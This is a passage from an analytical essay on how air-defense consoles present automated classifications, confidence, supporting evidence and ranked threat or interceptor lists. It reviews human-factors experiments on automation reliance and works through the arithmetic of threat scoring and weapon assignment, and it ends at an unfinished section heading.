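Bright symbols attract the eye, so on a crowded map an operator may overlook a faded one, and a doubtful track is often the one the operator most needs to check. These experiments weren't designed to detect this drawback of fading. A broken outline or a hatched fill could mark doubt without making the symbol harder to find.

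The choice of format may matter less than designers expect. In experiments in 2017 and 2019, Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39 to 1. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

### Alarms with more than two levels

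Confidence cues have worked better when people are busy with another task. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, and designers tend to set its threshold low so that it misses nothing. Most of its alarms may then be false, and people start to ignore them. A likelihood alarm has at least one more level, such as "possible" between "normal" and "danger".

Suppose a console gives 100 alarms in a night, 40 of them real. An operator who has time to check only 45, and picks them at random, would find about 18 of the real ones. If the console marks 45 alarms as urgent and 35 of those are real, the operator can check those instead and find 35, even though the classifier is no better than before.

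In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for a signal. They found that graded alarms, using either colors or a synthetic voice, could help people divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their workload. In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded and two-level alarms, again with a second task. With the graded alarm, people trusted the system more, complied with more of its alarms and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check the underlying data.

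*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that graded alarms may have helped in those experiments, while its own cue did not, because the people using the alarms had a second task. Its students had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. People who can check every case have less need for a cue about which ones to check. Air-defense operators, who may be watching forty tracks while talking on a voice circuit, are more like the people in the alarm experiments.

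### Recent experiments with AI confidence

Newer work on AI advice gives little reason to think that people have become better at using these figures. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a hard task on which people averaged 37.0% correct on their own. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but seeing its answers raised their accuracy only to 49.8%. If the AI was about as good on these questions as on earlier ones, they could have gained far more by copying every answer. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

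In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written statements were lies, with verdicts from a fictitious AI at five levels of confidence. The AI was 54% accurate for some people and 89% accurate for others. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they departed further from its verdicts when its confidence was higher, especially when the verdict was "deceptive". Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overrating their own ability to spot lies, and suggest that people are also reluctant to accuse someone of lying.

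The experiment assigned confidence levels at random, so "very confident" verdicts were no more likely to be right than "indecisive" ones. People had no good reason to follow the confident verdicts more, although those with the 89% accurate AI would have done well to follow every verdict. Part of the effect could also be arithmetic, because if people answered on the AI's own scale, anyone who ignored it would tend to land further from its extreme scores than from its middle ones. A crew that believes it's under attack also has much less reason to hesitate before accepting a verdict of "hostile" than a civilian has before accepting a verdict of "liar".

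In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their own decisions rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale with the AI's certainty, but by only about 0.14 points when the AI was right. Explanations of the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they felt they relied on the AI. These small effects suggest that people can be swayed by a machine's certainty more readily than they notice its mistakes, which makes an overconfident machine dangerous.

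### Overconfident scores and lost seconds

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks often reported confidence much higher than their accuracy, and that this gap was larger than in networks from earlier decades. They also found that dividing a network's raw scores by a single constant removed most of the gap in many cases. Engineers choose the constant using examples outside the training data.

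The correction works only while new cases resemble those examples. A network that engineers calibrated on test flights may be badly wrong in a war with different aircraft, jamming and ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft. A classifier would probably give a high score to a ghost track like the one Postol suggests led to the F/A-18 loss. It would probably also give the Tornado a high score if the score measured how well a track met the very broad criteria. Confidence cues can expose marginal labels, but not errors that look like clear cases. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the scores against results in each theater and recalibrating them, although a short war with few missiles provides little data for this.

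Crews can also misread a well-calibrated figure. An operator who sees "99%" may not know whether the computer recognizes 99% of missiles or whether 99% of its missile labels are right, and at the 2003 ratio those two rates were very far apart. Counts are easier to understand, so a console could show "7 of 10 tracks like this were missiles". When Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of this kind in 1995, 46% of answers used the correct reasoning with counts, against 16% with probabilities. Words take less effort than percentages or counts, and some officers prefer verbal threat levels, but "probable" can mean 55% to one person and 90% to another unless training fixes its meaning, as it did for the students with the uncrewed vehicles.

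Displays that help operators classify objects more accurately can also slow them down. In a 2014 experiment, fighter pilots classified objects using three displays. The first gave only text about the object, the second added the computer's suggested class, and the third also graphed the sensor readings next to past values and their uncertainty. Pilots made the most correct classifications with the third display and trusted it most. They took longer with the second and third displays than with text alone, and reported a slightly higher workload with the third. Uncertainty can't account for all the extra time, because adding only the suggested class also slowed the pilots. The better results can't be credited to the uncertainty alone either, because the third display showed it together with the sensor evidence.

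Tove Helldin reached a similar conclusion in a doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, after testing prototypes in several fields. Explaining a system's reasoning and performance can improve results and trust, but it may also add work and slow decisions. With a missile 33 seconds away, a slower decision could leave the crew no time to fire. But the students with the uncrewed vehicles were slower on low-confidence missions than on high-confidence ones, and extra time is most useful when a track is doubtful. A console could leave confident labels unmarked and add a cue only to doubtful ones. Operators would then need to know that an unmarked label means high confidence, not missing data.

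Showing doubt will also make operators reject some correct warnings. Suppose a low-confidence cue appears on 100 missile labels, of which 60 are correct. Without the cue, operators accept 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. With it, they accept 80% and 40%, so they let six more missiles through but make eight fewer mistaken shots. The cue is worth showing if a mistaken shot is more than 0.75 times as bad as a missed missile. It's usually safe to assume this over an area full of friendly aircraft, but not if the missiles are falling on a city and the wrong labels are mostly on radar clutter.

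A single figure also doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists four difficulties in combining identification evidence: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object (for instance when two tracks run close together), sources may contradict one another, or the object may be of a kind not included among the possibilities. All four could produce "60%", but an operator should respond to them differently. A few more seconds of tracking may clear up an imprecise reading, but they won't help if the computer has attached another aircraft's IFF reply to the track.

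*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes cues that gave users reasons to trust or doubt an automated aid instead of a confidence figure. The cues showed how old the aid's data were and how many sensors had detected the objective, either in a line of text or as a group of circles, with one circle per sensor and darker circles for older data. The aid pointed to the wrong place whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. An air-defense operator who knew that a missile label was based on a single radar could ask whether a different kind of sensor had seen a launch.

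## Showing the evidence behind a classification

In addition to the age of the data and the number of sensors, a console can list beside each track the readings that support the computer's classification and those that contradict it. For example, a crew that saw the label "ballistic missile" would also see that the track was falling as steeply as a missile but flying at a quarter of a missile's speed. The US Navy did much of the early work on such displays after two disasters in the Persian Gulf.

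In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had failed to recognize the threat. The following year, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

### What naval officers wanted to see

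A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed to the Vincennes shootdown, and the Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the console display the program produced. The display's users were a ship's commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors.

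In tests with existing consoles, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and held on to first impressions regardless of later information. Officers mostly judged a situation by matching it to ones they had met before, which accounted for 87% of the information exchanges that went into their assessments. In another 12%, they built a story to explain facts that didn't fit a familiar pattern. An evidence display is mainly useful for building these stories.

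Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, showed 16 officers drafts of the display. One window, called SABER, listed supporting evidence for up to three guesses at a time about a track's intent, such as attack, harassment or an aircraft in distress. It left out contrary evidence because the designers expected any such evidence to rule a guess out or to appear as support for another.

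This design made weak evidence look strong. "Descending" could appear under all three guesses, even though a fact that fits all three equally well doesn't help an officer choose between them. A second version left such items out, but nine of the eleven officers who compared the two preferred the full list because they worried they couldn't otherwise check what the system had considered.

Officers rated SABER and a similar window, which compared a track's behavior with a typical attack, as less useful than the rest of the display. Several said they cared more about whose aircraft a track was than about the intent behind it, since the rules of engagement depend on identity. They also disliked reading lists of text. One commanding officer remarked that anyone with time to use the window wouldn't need it, and some feared that studying one track would distract them from the others.

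Another draft used a grid to compare a track with several types of aircraft. Each column stood for a type and each row for a feature such as speed, height or IFF response. In the most popular version, green, yellow and red squares showed how well the track fitted each type. Officers slightly preferred this grid to a simple plot of speed against height because it included more data.

Some of them also saw a danger in it, because a mostly green column looks like the right answer even when a yellow column is just as possible. One commanding officer had tried a similar grid for identification and found in training that a crew following it blindly could shoot friendly aircraft. When teams later used a display with colored squares in simulated missions, they didn't much like it and didn't use it as intended, so the designers dropped it.

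Rummel also asked 11 officers how they would use the whole display. Five said they would study the evidence first and then consider priorities and responses. Three said they would start from the computer's suggestion and look for evidence to support it, and three said they would hardly use the display. Their answers were based on still pictures, so these groups are only a rough guide. An officer who starts from the computer's suggestion may treat a list of evidence as a justification for it, which makes the list less useful as a check.

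### Basis for Assessment

The TADMUS designers kept the idea of an evidence window in a display they called Basis for Assessment, and SABER was probably its forerunner. The window showed evidence for and against the current assessment of a track as a threat, a non-threat or an unknown. The officer could also look at the case for each alternative, including a list of the assumptions needed to accept it.

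Officers might be able to check some of the assumptions. For example, if a ship's officer had to assume that an aircraft was armed to call it a threat, the officer could ask the pilot of a nearby friendly aircraft to look. A Patriot crew with a missile 33 seconds away would not have time for this, but might have time to ask whether anyone had seen a launch.

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the whole display with eight experienced teams in a simulated combat information center. Each team had its usual consoles for four peacekeeping scenarios and the new display for two of them. The scenarios involved many ambiguous tracks and gave the teams little time.

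With the new display, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against an imminent threat. They exchanged fewer spoken messages about sensor data, presumably because they could read the data themselves. The display made no difference to how many tracks they warned or illuminated with radar.

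Observers checked once a minute where officers were looking, and in 66% of the checks it was at the new display. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. They mostly used the windows showing a track's current data, its past height and range, and the planned responses to it. They thought Basis for Assessment helped substantially when the data conflicted and there was time to study them, and they rated it highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

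These ratings are opinions, and the experiment couldn't measure what each window contributed. The gains in spotting critical tracks and defending the ship address failures like the Stark's. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often teams fired on harmless aircraft with and without the display, so the test provides little evidence about whether it helps prevent mistakes like the Vincennes's.

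### Eighteen cues

Officers later complained that the computer's method of assessing threats was too simple, and the Navy paid for further studies of how people make this judgment. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarized the results in 2002. The participants were Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years' air-defense experience at sea. They drew on 18 cues between them but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early people used it, and six stood out:

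| Critical cue, most important first | What it tells the officer |
|---|---|
| Origin | Which country the aircraft probably came from |
| IFF mode | Whether it answers as a friendly or perhaps neutral aircraft |
| Intelligence report | What other sources have learned |
| Altitude | How high it is, and whether it is climbing or descending |
| Proximity to an airlane | Whether it is near a known commercial route |
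| Radar emissions | What kind of radar it is using |

The other twelve were its speed, course, range, maneuvers, closest expected approach to the ship, position relative to the range of its weapons, visible weapons, number of aircraft, coordination with other tracks, and position over land or sea, along with the nearness of friendly forces and the visibility.

Officers first guessed the kind of aircraft, and that guess set what they expected to see. An officer who took a track for an airliner might expect it to be above 20,000 feet. If it was at 10,000 feet, the officer became less sure that it was an airliner and looked at more cues. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, officers explained the mismatch, such as by suggesting another cause for the reading or a plausible purpose for the flight. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone changed their guess about the kind of aircraft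 because of conflicting data.

The original guess can become steadily less likely even while each explanation for a conflicting reading sounds reasonable. Explaining away a reading is often sensible, because airliners do descend to land and transponders do fail. Particular cues also influenced the officers more than the overall pattern did, and one surprising reading among the top six could change their threat rating.

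The researchers built these habits into an algorithm that rates threat from 1 to 7. It starts from a baseline for the assumed kind of aircraft and adjusts it for each cue. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm checks the six critical cues first and checks others only if something doesn't fit.

Its ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced officers. The reported p-value of 0.022 fits a correlation of that size with ten data points, so the comparison probably covered about ten tracks. With so few tracks, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.14 to 0.93. The algorithm may also agree with the officers where they are wrong, so the correlation doesn't show that its ratings are accurate.

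### A window with bars for and against

Liebhaber and Feher then proposed a Threat Window, which would open when the operator hooked a track, preferably on the map near the track's symbol. Its expanded form lists the cues in order of importance, with the readings in a central column. Bars on the left show how much each reading raises the threat rating, and bars on the right show how much each lowers it. The list has to contain the same cues the algorithm uses, so that the operator sees the real basis for the rating.

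The rating appears only as High, Medium or Low. Air-defense officers had said that a number would suggest more precision than such a judgment has. But the window also includes a graph of the track's past ratings with seven horizontal lines, so an operator could still estimate the number.

Liebhaber and Feher wanted a complete list partly to stop people relying on a few favorite cues, yet the window dims everything except the top six. Dimming the rest makes the window faster to read but may encourage that same reliance.

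Liebhaber and Feher proposed this display but did not test whether it reduces errors. They predict that it will lead to fewer missed threats and false alarms, based on officers' preferences, their own studies of how officers judge threats, and earlier research on graphs and words. They call for a usability study.

Listing the reasons for a classification might keep operators from counting the same evidence twice. If the Patriot console had listed "no IFF reply" among the reasons for labeling the Tornado a missile, the crew might have realized that their own interrogation added little evidence.

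### The order in which evidence arrives

A display that gathers the evidence in one place could also reduce errors that come from receiving it piece by piece. Suppose that a missing IFF reply is 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, a steep descent toward the battery is 10 times as likely, and a position in a friendly air corridor is one-fifth as likely. If the cues are otherwise independent, together they multiply the odds of a missile by

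20 × 10 × 1/5 = 40

The answer is the same in any order, so a crew that weighed the cues consistently would reach the same judgment whichever came first.

*Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports an experiment with Patriot officers on the simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order made different identifications and took different engagement actions. Adelman, Bresnick and three colleagues published research on these order effects in Patriot officers in 1996.

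In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk on this research, Adelman gave an explanation that fits the Navy's findings. Officers' first impression prevails if they can explain away the latest information; otherwise, the latest information has more influence. The effect occurred in two-person teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator does not necessarily prevent it.

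The order in which officers see evidence can change how they interpret it. An officer who sees first that a track is in a friendly corridor, and then that it hasn't sent an IFF reply, may assume its transponder is broken. An officer who sees the same two facts in reverse order may already suspect an attack, and then decide that the enemy is using the corridor as cover.

Showing all the cues together would keep the early ones in view, but the operator still has to read them in some order. Liebhaber and Feher recommend always putting the most important first, partly because of these experiments. That way, the cue at the top would at least not depend on which reading arrived first. Nobody appears to have tested whether a fixed order removes the effect on a Patriot console.

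### Putting the verdict on the data

Another approach is to attach the computer's verdict to the data the operator needs to judge independently. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett tested this with a much simpler task in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*. They analyzed data from 56 students who had to decide quickly whether a vertical bar was short or long. For some students, half the bars were long, and for others only about a tenth were.

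Each student used four displays. One showed only the bar, and another colored the bar green or red to show an aid's classification, which was right 95% of the time. A third added a line at the best cutoff between short and long, so the student could see whether the bar crossed it. The fourth colored that line to show the aid's classification.

Both the line and the aid helped students tell the bars apart. But students worked less efficiently with the aid than without it, and adding the line made them no faster. Their performance also depended strongly on which displays they had used first, perhaps because they carried over a way of working from one display to the next.

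The experiment provides weaker evidence about rare targets than its design suggests. Students who saw few long bars took 0.46 seconds on average to answer correctly, while the aid's color appeared after a random delay averaging 0.68 seconds. They had probably answered before the color appeared on about half the trials with the aid. The one-in-ten rate of long bars is also high compared with one missile for every 4,000 friendly flights. The result is a reason to test combined displays with air-defense crews before assuming that they help.

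### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The AI was about as accurate as the people using it, and the tasks included judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Designers often expect people to reject wrong advice once they can see the reasons for it, but this result contradicts that. It fits the 2026 experiment on calibrated reliance, in which explanations raised only people's confidence.

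Professional skill doesn't reliably solve the problem. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy was 9.1 points below the unaided level, even though the highlights could fall on areas unrelated to the disease.

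Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2023, ran five studies with 731 people, mostly using mazes in which an AI suggested the exit. People accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem unaided. Explanations were of little use when checking them took as much effort as solving the problem.

By this standard, a bar labeled "speed raises threat" is a poor explanation on its own, because the operator must again trust the computer. A label reading "Speed 250 meters a second; ballistic missiles usually above 1,000" would let the operator spot the error quickly. As Liebhaber and Feher describe it, the Threat Window includes the reading but not the expected range. Rummel's grid showed both when an officer clicked on a square, but few officers would want to click through squares during an attack.

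### Evidence without a verdict

A more radical design leaves out the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, argues that recommendations take control away from people and don't match how they make decisions. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which a person chooses possible answers to consider and the computer supplies evidence for and against each. Basis for Assessment came close to this in the 1990s, but it still displayed the system's own threat assessment.

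Miller's paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment. In 2024, Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against several answers than when given a recommendation, and they relied less on wrong advice. They were also slightly more likely to fail to use correct help, which in air defense could mean letting a missile through. The participants weren't air-defense crews, so the size of either effect on a real console is unknown.

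The method used by Le and colleagues measures each fact by its "weight of evidence", the logarithm of how many times as likely the fact is if an answer is true as if it is false. With logarithms to base 10, the three cues in the Patriot example have these weights:

| Cue | Times as likely from a missile | Weight for "missile" |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 20 | +1.3 |
| Steep descent toward the battery | 10 | +1.0 |
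| In a friendly air corridor | 1/5 | −0.7 |
| All three together | 40 | +1.6 |

Weights suit a bar display because they add up, and a fact that fits both answers equally well, as "descending" might, gets no bar. But the display can mislead badly if it leaves out how common missiles are. At one missile for every 4,000 friendly flights, the starting weight is −3.6. Adding the evidence brings it to −2.0, or odds of 1 to 100 that the track is a missile. Although the cues point strongly toward a missile, the track is still almost certainly an aircraft. An evidence display for a battery would therefore need a bar for the starting odds, which would be the longest on the screen.

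Designers still influence the crew when a console shows evidence without a verdict, because they choose which classifications the computer can assess. If the choices are "missile" and "aircraft", a crew looking at a ghost track will find good evidence for a missile and very little for an aircraft. There may be nothing there, but the crew can consider that only if "radar error" is also a choice.

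## Ranked threat lists and prioritized weapon options

An evidence display helps a crew judge one track. In a raid, the crew must also decide which tracks to deal with first and how many interceptors to fire at each. An air-defense computer scores the threats and assigns weapons to them, and the console usually presents the results as a list.

### How a computer scores threats

Scoring starts with geometry. Suppose an aircraft is 40 kilometers east and 10 kilometers north of a defended town, flying due west at 250 meters a second. If it keeps going straight, it will come closest to the town in 160 seconds, passing 10 kilometers to the north. In general, if r is the track's position relative to the town and v is its velocity, the time until its closest approach is

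t = −(r · v) / |v|²

and its distance from the town at that moment is |r + vt|. For a ballistic missile, the computer predicts where and when it will land instead.

The computer then puts the time, the miss distance and the value of the threatened place on a common scale and combines them. The simplest method is a weighted average, as in this invented example, where 1 is the most dangerous:

| Track | Urgency | Closeness | Value of the place | Score with equal weights | Score if urgency counts double |
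|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

B ranks first when all factors have equal weight, but doubling the weight of urgency puts A first. An operator who sees only the order can't tell that it depends on the weight the designer gave urgency.

An average also lets a high score on one measure offset a low score on another. With equal weights, a fast aircraft near a valuable target could score 1 for urgency, 1 for value and 0 for closeness because it will pass 50 kilometers away. Its average of 0.67 would rank it level with A. Multiplying the scores instead would give it zero, but a single bad reading could then put a real attacker at the bottom of the list.

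The score is calculated on the assumption that the computer's classification is correct. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as happened with the Tornado, the resulting high rank is not further evidence of an attack.

Liebhaber and Feher wanted a system whose priority list would closely match the lists people make. Operators would probably be more willing to accept such a system.

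### Matching interceptors to threats

The standard formula for assigning weapons adds up the value the defenders can expect to lose. Let Vᵢ be the value of what threat i will destroy if nothing stops it, and let pᵢⱼ be the chance that interceptor j stops it. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan sends interceptor j at threat i, and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is

L = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The computer searches for the plan with the smallest L, assigning each interceptor to at most one threat. If every interceptor has the same chance p of success and they succeed or fail independently, a threat with n interceptors assigned to it adds V × (1 − p)ⁿ to L.

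Suppose three missiles are heading for assets worth 10, 6 and 3, and the battery has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success.

| Plan | Expected loss, asset worth 10 | Asset worth 6 | Asset worth 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor for each threat | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Two for the first, one for the second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| One for the first, two for the second | 3.0 | 0.54 | 3.0 | 6.54 |
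| Three for the first | 0.27 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.27 |

The top two plans tie. Both send one interceptor at each of the two most serious threats and differ only in where they send the third. Using it as a second shot to defend the most valuable asset saves 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1, the same as using it as a first shot to defend the least valuable asset (3 × 0.7 = 2.1).

A commander might still care a great deal which plan the battery uses. With one interceptor for each threat, there is a 34% chance of losing nothing and a 30% chance of losing the most valuable asset. Doubling up cuts the risk to that asset to 9% but makes the loss of the least valuable one certain. A ranked list has to put one plan first, and the program may choose it only because it found that plan first, so the operator sees a preference that isn't in the calculation.

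Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem because nobody knows an interceptor's chance of success in a war to within one percentage point. If the chance is 0.71, one interceptor for each threat is slightly better, with a loss of 5.51 against 5.58 for doubling up. If it is 0.69, doubling up is better, with a loss of 5.82 against 5.89.

The formula also assumes that the battery commits all its interceptors at once. If there is time to see how the first shots turn out, the crew can fire at the two most serious threats and save the third interceptor for the most serious one that survives. The first two shots both succeed 49% of the time, only the first succeeds 21% of the time, only the second succeeds 21% of the time, and both fail 9% of the time. The expected loss is

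0.49 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 4.8 + 0.21 × 6.0 + 0.09 × 12.0 ≈ 3.8

Waiting therefore cuts the expected loss by a third, yet a list of ways to fire three interceptors now wouldn't include it.

Real problems are much larger. There are about 350 million ways to divide 32 identical interceptors among ten threats. A computer can solve that case easily by repeatedly giving the next interceptor to whichever threat it would reduce most. The problem becomes hard when each interceptor has a different chance of stopping each threat. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. If a program has only a few seconds to answer, the plan at the top of its list may be good but not the best possible by the program's scoring measure.

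### Patriot's engagement queue

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early field manual for the system, describes Patriot's threat list, the "to-be-engaged queue" (TBEQ), which holds the most threatening targets that the system could engage. The queue appears on both consoles in the battery's control station and in the battalion's coordination center. Later software may work differently.

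In automatic mode, the computer takes targets from the queue and may move on to the next one if it can't engage the top one immediately. In semi-automatic mode, operators engage targets "primarily in the order of the TBEQ". They still decide whether to fire at the top track, but the computer's ranking largely determines which track they consider.

The coordination center can narrow the choice further. When its operator presses "engage" for a target, an alert appears on the battery's console. Acknowledging the alert hooks the track, and the battery operator then presses "engage" to fire. The automatic hook means the battery operator doesn't have to search a crowded map for the track and can check its details more easily. But it also presents the operator with a single track that both the computer and battalion headquarters have already picked out.

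The operator at one console starts and monitors engagements, while the operator at the other makes sure that the battery doesn't engage friendly aircraft. This division of labor should be a much better check if the second operator looks at the track's data and the IFF response than if both operators rely on the same label.

The computer's decisions depend on weights and values that the crew or battalion enters before the battle, including a list of defended assets. The manual omits the weights, which are classified. If nobody has entered a new field hospital as a defended asset, a missile heading for it may rank too low, and the operator would see no obvious reason on the display to question its rank.

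The battalion's computer drops tracks when its track file is full. It drops remote tracks first, then friendly aircraft and low-threat hostile ones beyond a set range. The console shows how far this process has gone, but an operator can't hook a track that the computer has dropped. A battery can also stop searching part of its sector without changing the boundaries on the battalion's map. An alert reports the change, but an operator who misses it may see no tracks in that area and think it has no aircraft in it.

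### What soldiers wanted the queue to show

In the 1990s, the Army was developing THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot does. THAAD's engagement queue was a table with a row for each track and ten columns, and operators sometimes had to scroll to find what they needed. Markert, Knapp and Reynolds (1996), in *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, asked five soldiers and a few of the system's design engineers which columns mattered most.

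The participants read a description of a situation and had 20 seconds to circle the three most useful items and cross out the three least useful. One situation involved routine monitoring, and the other involved new intelligence about what the enemy's missiles could do. An item scored +1 if everyone in the group circled it and −1 if everyone crossed it out.

| Item | Soldiers, routine | Soldiers, new intelligence | Engineers, routine | Engineers, new intelligence |
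|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset threatened | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Type of missile | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Threat priority | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Time left to launch an interceptor | 0 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Coverage by lower-level defenses | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Soldiers rated the threatened asset and the type of missile above the priority rating. They could also check both against other information, such as reports of which missiles the enemy had. Markert and colleagues recommended placing those two columns prominently, such as on the far left. The engineers' scores move in steps of a third, which suggests that there were only three engineers. With groups this small, one person's answer could change the order. The study also measured what people wanted to see, not whether it improved their decisions.

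The engineers had good reason to want the time left to launch. Suppose the most serious threat is to an asset worth 10 and the operator has 40 seconds to fire at it, while the next is to an asset worth 6 and the operator has 8 seconds. The operator needs 6 seconds to handle each threat and fires one interceptor at each, with a 0.7 chance of success. If the operator handles the most serious threat first, the second shot misses its deadline and the expected loss is 3 + 6 = 9. In reverse order, both shots leave in time and the expected loss is 4.8. A list ordered by danger therefore needs to show deadlines, or the computer needs to include them in the ranking.

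Both groups wanted to move the lower-level coverage column to the background, although coverage can change which threat should come first. If a Patriot battery has a 0.7 chance of stopping the missile heading for the asset worth 10, the expected loss is only 3 if the THAAD crew holds its fire. An uncovered missile heading for the asset worth 6 is then the more serious threat for THAAD. The column could safely go in the background if the computer had already accounted for coverage in the ranking, but operators would need to know whether it had.

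### How a list steers the choice

People tend to choose what is at the top of a list, partly because the top item is usually the best. In 2007, Bing Pan and colleagues reversed the order of Google's search results for some students without telling them. The students still favored links near the top, even though Google had ranked those lowest. A trained operator choosing a target has far more at stake than a student choosing a link, but also less time to read the whole list.

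Rank numbers also don't show the gaps between scores. In the equal-weights example, A is only 0.03 behind B, while C is 0.37 behind A, but a plain list just ranks them B, A, C. An operator with a small reason to prefer A, such as a radio report about B, should probably act on that reason, because the two scores are nearly equal. The same reason would be too weak to justify moving C ahead of either. The console could show this by grouping A and B as "about equal" and listing C separately.

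Close scores also make a list unstable. Suppose each radar update adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. A and B would appear in the wrong order about a third of the time and swap places at more than 40% of updates. An operator reaching for the second row might select a different track from the one they had just read about. The computer could wait until one track leads by a set margin before changing the order, but this would also delay the change when a track really does become more dangerous. It could also freeze the row the operator is working on while the others move.

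A list that shows only its top few entries can hide a track that scored almost as high as the last one shown. Adding a count such as "3 of 17" and the next track's score would take little space and would warn the operator when the scores on either side of the cutoff were close.

### Ranked missiles or an unranked list

Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes a direct test of ranking. The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight, for example when an enemy missile launcher suddenly appears. With up to 128 missiles in the air, no controller could check each one's fuel and warhead in time. The designers therefore planned for the computer to find the candidates for redirection, but they were less sure whether it should also rank them.

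Sixty-four engineering students trained for about 90 minutes and then solved two problems on paper, one with ranking and one without. A table listed missiles down the side and targets across the top. If a missile could reach the new target, its cell showed how long the controller had left to redirect it. In the ranked version, each candidate missile also had a circle, black for the best fit and white for a poor one. The computer calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and target, and how long the missile could circle while waiting.

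For half the students, the situation included intelligence that the computer couldn't use and that made its first choice wrong. For instance, a controller might know that another target was likely to appear soon and that the best missile should be saved for it.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but their accuracy was not significantly different. When they had the ranking, they were right less often if its first choice was wrong. They were no slower in that case, so there is no sign that the conflict with the intelligence made them stop and think.

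The experiment doesn't show that the ranking caused the wrong answers. It compared students who had a good ranking with students who had a bad one, and a problem that includes extra intelligence may be harder with any display. The researchers would have needed to compare the bad ranking with an unranked table for the same problem. They also used a statistical test designed for paired answers from the same people, but different students apparently received the good and bad rankings. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that the results don't establish cause and effect, though they thought the results suggested the aid created a bias.

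They left the ranking out of the next prototype. The computer would find all the missiles that could reach the target, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. This was a cautious choice for a weapon that nobody had yet operated, and they planned to reconsider it after more testing. It fits their task because the computer can apply clear rules about fuel and warhead type to exclude missiles, but choosing the best one depends on facts it may not have. An air-defense console could likewise exclude launchers that can't reach a track and leave the rest unranked. But the students decided faster with ranking, which is a serious argument for including it if a slower decision would make the shot too late.

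### One proposed route, or tools to explore several

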